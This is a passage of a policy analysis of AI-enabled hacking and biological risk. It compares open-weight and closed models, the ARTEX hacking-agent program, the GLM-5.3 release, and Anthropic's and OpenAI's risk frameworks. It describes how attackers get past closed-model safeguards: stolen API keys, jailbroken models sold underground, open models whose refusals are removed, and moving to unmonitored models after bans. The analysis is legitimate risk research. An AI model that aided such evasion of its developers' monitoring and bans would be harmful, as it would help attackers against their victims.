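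Counts of installations are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Researchers knew of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels in early November. ThreatRoundup reports a later count of 8,427, based on crawl data from June to 24 November, but some of these panels belonged to researchers and professional testers.

### Whether bans stop attackers or move them

How much a ban helps depends on what the attacker does next. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a skilled actor has a 12 per cent chance of success with an unprotected closed model and 10 per cent with the open one. If a developer bans 100 such people and they all switch to the open model, the bans prevent only two expected successes. Banning 100 novices who cannot run the open model also prevents two, because their chance falls from 2 per cent to zero. Bans can therefore be as useful against weak attackers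 as against strong ones, even though strong attackers do far more harm.

Attackers can now move away from closed models more easily. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that open-weight models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services, that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, and that hackers were growing more comfortable with AI in their usual work. The first two changes make it possible to leave a closed model, and the third makes it likely that a banned attacker will look for another model instead of giving up AI.

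Taking down ARTEX could do little once people had copies, as with a model's weights. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but about 90 per cent of the exposed control panels in the later count (7,596 of 8,427) first appeared after that date. The removal did not necessarily cause the growth, because publicity about the attacks may have attracted new users.

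Yet many attackers kept using closed models when they could have switched to open-weight ones. The hacktivist built a scanner to find exposed API keys. Anthropic describes a trade in which thieves sell such keys to brokers, who supply them to fraudulent resellers. People would have had less reason to steal access to a paid model if a free one had been just as useful.

Attackers have other reasons to steal keys, though. A stolen key gives them computing power at someone else's expense, whereas a server that can run a large open model costs hundreds of dollars a day. The key also hides their identity behind the owner's. For an attacker with a stolen key, the closed model is cheaper than the open one and may be nearly as private, even though cost and privacy are usually advantages of open weights. Some attackers may also know Claude better.

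The behavior of the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies is harder to explain this way. The attacker already had working keys from several providers but tried more than a dozen ways to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Access might have been valuable to resell, but the attacker most likely expected the new model to do something the available ones could not.

These cases are also nearly out of date. Anthropic's report ends in August 2026, the month Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights. The report is evidence that some attackers valued closed models more than GLM-5.2 and earlier open models. By the autumn, most of the ARTEX users investigators could observe had chosen Chinese models, even though the program also accepts Claude and GPT.

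Together, the two records suggest that attackers want different things. Many are satisfied with a cheap open model because their targets have ordinary weaknesses, so a closed model adds little. A smaller group wants the strongest model available and will steal to get it. That group probably accounts for most of a closed developer's remaining marginal risk in hacking, and it is also the hardest to keep out with bans and identity checks.

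Once a banned attacker moves from Claude to a self-hosted model, Anthropic can no longer warn the next victim or tell the authorities what tools the attacker is building. The success rates don't measure this loss. If the open model is equally useful, the ban leaves the harm unchanged and makes it harder to see. The developer should still ban the attacker, because keeping the account open would mean knowingly helping. But the loss of visibility makes it more valuable to investigate before and during the ban, since this may be the last time anyone sees the attacker's plans.

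### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

In April, people could only guess what would happen if anyone could download a model like Claude Mythos. In late August, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic likened to Mythos Preview. If access to such a model was enough to cause a disaster, signs of one should have appeared after that release.

A little over a month later, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that if Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. This was a response to people such as Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic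 had also warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences.

The evidence available at the time supported Lambert. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Black October made Lambert nervous about the argument. On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by it, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. Lambert still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure, which was happening, and public infrastructure failing,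 which was not.

Lambert's critics expected trouble from models like this one. Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in that warning. Saxe had already argued in more detail, about GLM-5.2, that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If he is right, the harm would appear as a gradual increase in ordinary crime, and the absence of a spectacular attack after one month would be weak evidence against it.

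Timing is a more basic problem for Lambert's conclusion about Mythos. Between April and late August, a few defenders had access to Mythos, and software makers fixed flaws at record speed over the summer. Criminals who had obtained Mythos in April would have faced much weaker defences. GLM-5.3's release shows what happened when such a model became public after months of preparation, and allowing time for that preparation was one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos.

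The experiment also has no control group, so it can't show whether GLM-5.3 caused the rise that the NCSC reported. The rise began in September, just after Z.AI released the weights. But ARTEX, a free program that turns cheap models into teams of hacking agents, had appeared in July, and the FBI dated its malicious use to August at the latest. Attackers' installations ran mainly DeepSeek models. ARTEX could have produced much the same rise if Z.AI had never released GLM-5.3. Any attackers who ran GLM-5.3 privately would also be the least likely to appear in the record.

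So far, events fit Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than Wiblin's prediction of a disaster, since the attacks have been numerous and fast but have mostly exploited old weaknesses. These attacks do not show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April, and they provide very little evidence about GLM-5.3. Investigators could learn more by recording which model each exposed ARTEX installation used, week by week, and how far its attacks got. If attackers with GLM-5.3 broke into no more organisations than similar attackers with DeepSeek Flash, a large lead on hacking benchmarks would be adding little to real criminal attacks. If they got much further, there would be more reason to worry about the models that closed developers hold back than the 2026 record alone provides.

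## How developers' risk policies count open models

Developers have to decide whether to release a closed model before anyone can know how criminals will use it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies for these decisions. Both define some dangerous capabilities by comparison with the tools available several years ago, but consider rivals' current models when deciding how to respond to those capabilities.

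### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Before this year's rewrite, the policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It warns that if one company paused to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

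Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. The first group includes keeping or improving the filters, access controls and security it now uses against chemical and biological weapons, even if an open model matches Claude.

Such a model also does not change the threshold for novel weapons. Claude crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use Claude in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. A new Claude model could therefore cross the threshold even if an open-weight model offered the same help. The threshold tests uplift because it concerns what a team could accomplish with the model.

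Rivals matter more in the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each one has to assess the absolute risk that remains after Anthropic's protections. Anthropic may also argue that its own models add relatively little, given the risks that other AI systems pose. If it relies partly on that argument to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must:

- compare its models' capabilities and protections with those of relevant competitors;
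- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- describe the benefits of continuing;
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. That promise matters more than the extra approvals, because it lets readers see risk that a marginal comparison leaves out.

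The comparison Anthropic's policy requires is broader than benchmark parity because it includes protections, but it doesn't test whether two models give equal uplift. Anthropic doesn't have to show whether a novice could run the rival's model, or how often that model would finish a long task. The policy never mentions open-weight models. Its definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which fits downloaded weights better than a rival's closed service because nobody can withdraw weights that have been downloaded. But Anthropic decides which competitors are relevant.

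In the policy's appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay any model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, as needed, if it has a clear lead or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. A single open-weight release at that level could end both commitments. Anthropic would no longer have the lead, and the open model's developer would struggle to show that it had contained the risk when users can remove the model's refusals.

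Under a third commitment, which is not limited to such models, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better protections if it can do so at similar or lower cost. None of the three commitments allows Anthropic to weaken its own protections because a competitor's are weak.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still prefers honesty about what a company can do to promises that the company would not keep.

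### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, was an early test of the new approach. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. Anthropic rates the biological risk as low but not negligible.

For novel weapons, Anthropic breaks a catastrophe into three steps and estimates the probability of each:

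- a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon: 1 to 10 per cent;
- an attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19: 1 to 10 per cent;
- somebody then releases it, deliberately or by accident: 5 to 20 per cent per decade.

Anthropic treats a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz asks how many groups these estimates are based on. The number appears to be ten. Multiplying the highest values (10% × 10% × 20%) gives 0.2% per group, or 2% (1 in 50) for ten groups. The lowest values give 0.0005% per group, or 0.005% (1 in 20,000) for ten groups.

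Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low, including the chance of an accidental release. In his view, a large state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try.

These figures describe absolute risk. To find Claude's marginal risk, Anthropic would have to repeat the calculation for a world without Claude, and the result would depend on which open models that world contained. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of trying to build a weapon, and a finished weapon has a 20 per cent chance of release. If Claude raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5 to 10 per cent, the risk per decade rises from 1 to 2 per cent. If an open model has already raised the chance of success to 9 per cent, the absolute risk with Claude is still 2 per cent, but Claude adds only 0.2 percentage points.

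Even 0.2 percentage points would be serious. Anthropic estimates that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Spread over a decade, 0.2 points is 0.02 points a year, about a fiftieth of that chance, so the expected damage would still be several billion dollars a year.

Nobody has measured how much an open model raises such a group's chance of success. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's evidence as realistic biology tasks, comparisons with experts, and uplift trials, including a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift. That study is probably the Active Site laboratory trial, which produced almost the same estimate. But no group in that trial used an open model, so its result can't show how much uplift Claude adds beyond what an open model gives. A precise claim about Claude's marginal risk in biology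 would have to rest on expert judgement.

Anthropic also uses a human baseline, assuming that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons and so gain little extra ability from AI. Mowshowitz replies that making the work much easier still matters, and that calling a group "well-resourced" comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The report lists biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research as core threats, but not hacking. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, although he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough. Anthropic's most formal risk assessment therefore does not centre on the field with the best evidence about open models, which includes Epoch AI's browser attacks and the FBI's findings on ARTEX.

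### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, this one is fixed at a past date, so a recent open model does not reduce the measured uplift of a new closed one.

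However, if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

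OpenAI announced the clause with the sentence "we may adjust our requirements," and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the clause's conditions immediately afterwards, and they make it much stricter than the sentence suggests.

A developer can keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival and still increase risk, though. In the earlier worked example, expected successes rise from 12.8 to 20 when a closed developer removes its refusals and filters but keeps monitoring. Its safeguards are still stronger than those of an open model that anyone can run unmonitored, so the change would meet the promise but violate the condition about overall risk.

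The condition about overall risk is the closest either company comes to a test of equal uplift. To apply it properly, OpenAI would have to estimate which attackers would switch to its model and how much better they would do. Equal benchmark scores would not be enough to estimate this, and the framework doesn't give a method or define a "meaningful" increase.

In practice, OpenAI might rely on benchmarks to assess a rival's open-weight model. It screens its own models mainly with automated tests that approximate dangerous abilities, and uses laboratory studies or other expert work when it needs stronger evidence. It could download the rival's model and run the same tests, which would be far easier than organising a trial with people.

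Open models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't attach the clause's conditions to that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's seem sufficient without OpenAI formally changing its requirements.

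The distinction between High and Critical became important in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model with Critical hacking capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

GLM-5.3 may meet OpenAI's High threshold, which includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It probably falls short of Critical, since Epoch AI's researchers used it to break into Firefox but failed with Chrome. If so, OpenAI might be able to use GLM-5.3 to justify changing safeguards for a High model, but not for Astra.

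The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework after its early assessment of Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Small steps and a rising total

A policy that compares each release with the models already available can approve every release while the total danger keeps rising. Let R₀ be the expected harm before the first release, R₁ the harm after it, and so on. The marginal risk of each release is the difference between two neighbouring values, and the differences add up:

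**(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀**

A limit on the risk each release adds doesn't limit the total risk, because companies can keep releasing models. Suppose every company follows a rule that no release may raise expected harm by more than 5 per cent, and the industry releases one model a month. After two years, expected harm could be about 3.2 times its original level (1.05²⁴) without any company breaking the rule.

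Open weights make this problem harder to reverse. A baseline raised by an open model stays raised until defences improve, so the next closed model appears to add less.

A closed developer may also have helped to create the open model it compares itself with, for example through distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Mowshowitz reports that the August Risk Report discusses distillation and other ways Anthropic speeds up its rivals, including their use of Claude in their own development, what they learn from Anthropic's research, and the investment that Anthropic's success attracts.

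This effect could be larger than the marginal risk a developer normally counts. Suppose the worked example describes one month, in which the protected closed model adds 0.8 expected successes and the open model adds 10. If the closed model's existence brought the open model's release forward by two months, it also caused 20 extra expected successes. A developer that treats the open model as part of the world would miss all 20. Some of the risk from other AI systems is therefore not "unavoidable", at least before those systems exist.

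Anthropic answers the objection about small steps by saying that one developer can't control the total. Even if it withdrew Claude, nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3. The worked example supports this, within its limits, since withdrawing the protected closed model would prevent only 0.8 of 12.8 expected successes.

But the reply does not justify weaker protections, because removing all of them would raise the total to 32. It is also least convincing for a model with abilities that no open model has matched, because its developer can lower the total until rivals catch up by delaying the model or restricting access.

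Every company can give the same reply, so total risk can rise even if each is right about its own effect. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, deciding which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until that happens, companies could publish two figures for each threat: how much risk the new model adds beyond existing models, and how much total risk has risen since a fixed date. OpenAI and Anthropic already have suitable dates, in 2021 and 2023 respectively.

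### The case for and against open release

How much closed models appear to add also depends on how many powerful open models governments and companies allow. Amodei made his statement amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that this ban would do nothing to address misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

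Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks dangerous open models may carry more risk than closed models, because developers can do little to guard or monitor them and cannot recall them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that this would work only if China took part. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules for open models, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

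AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict a powerful open model only when strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. The essay concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, but argues that others besides the developer can guard against misuse. Security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. It adds that keeping the best models closed would leave businesses and public agencies dependent on a few large firms for tools that they cannot inspect or adapt.

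Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. In August 2025, it said that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". In a later hacking trial by Yu and colleagues, an open model greatly helped people break into a network. That advantage is not negligible, though the trial is not evidence of catastrophic harm, the essay's main concern. The essay's argument about uncertainty still matters in biology, because the evidence there is still weak.

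The two positions are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests, because the essay would accept required outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. They differ more over what to assume when the results are unclear, in which case the essay would normally allow the release. Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models are riskier, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

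The case for caution is stronger in biology than in hacking because Mozilla can fix a browser flaw within days, but nobody can undo a pandemic that quickly. Delaying an open release has real drawbacks for users, but it seems justified when a model might give serious help with a biological weapon and the tests can't rule that out.

### Evidence that an open model is a substitute

A developer that wants to claim its closed model adds no risk because an open one already exists would have to show this for every group of attackers it worries about, including those who would use both models together. It should compare the two models as attackers would use them, and count known failures of its own protections, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors chatted with its models without biological filters. The table lists what a risk assessor could ask for on each of the six differences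 between open and closed models.

| Difference | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cost | The price and speed of the open model, both self-hosted and through a third-party host, and its hacking or biology scores in the compressed version that an attacker could afford to run |
| Ease of use | A trial in which novices start without a working model, and those who never get one running count as failures |
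| Agent software | Scores for each model in the best software available for it, and a measure of what any tools exclusive to the closed service add |
| Reliability | Success rates for complete tasks, over enough attempts to reveal a large gap, and with active defenders for hacking |
| Refusals | The time and skill needed to get sustained help from each model, and how capable the open model remains after someone removes its refusals |
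| Monitoring | How quickly the closed developer stops misuse, how much harm happens first, and what banned users do next |
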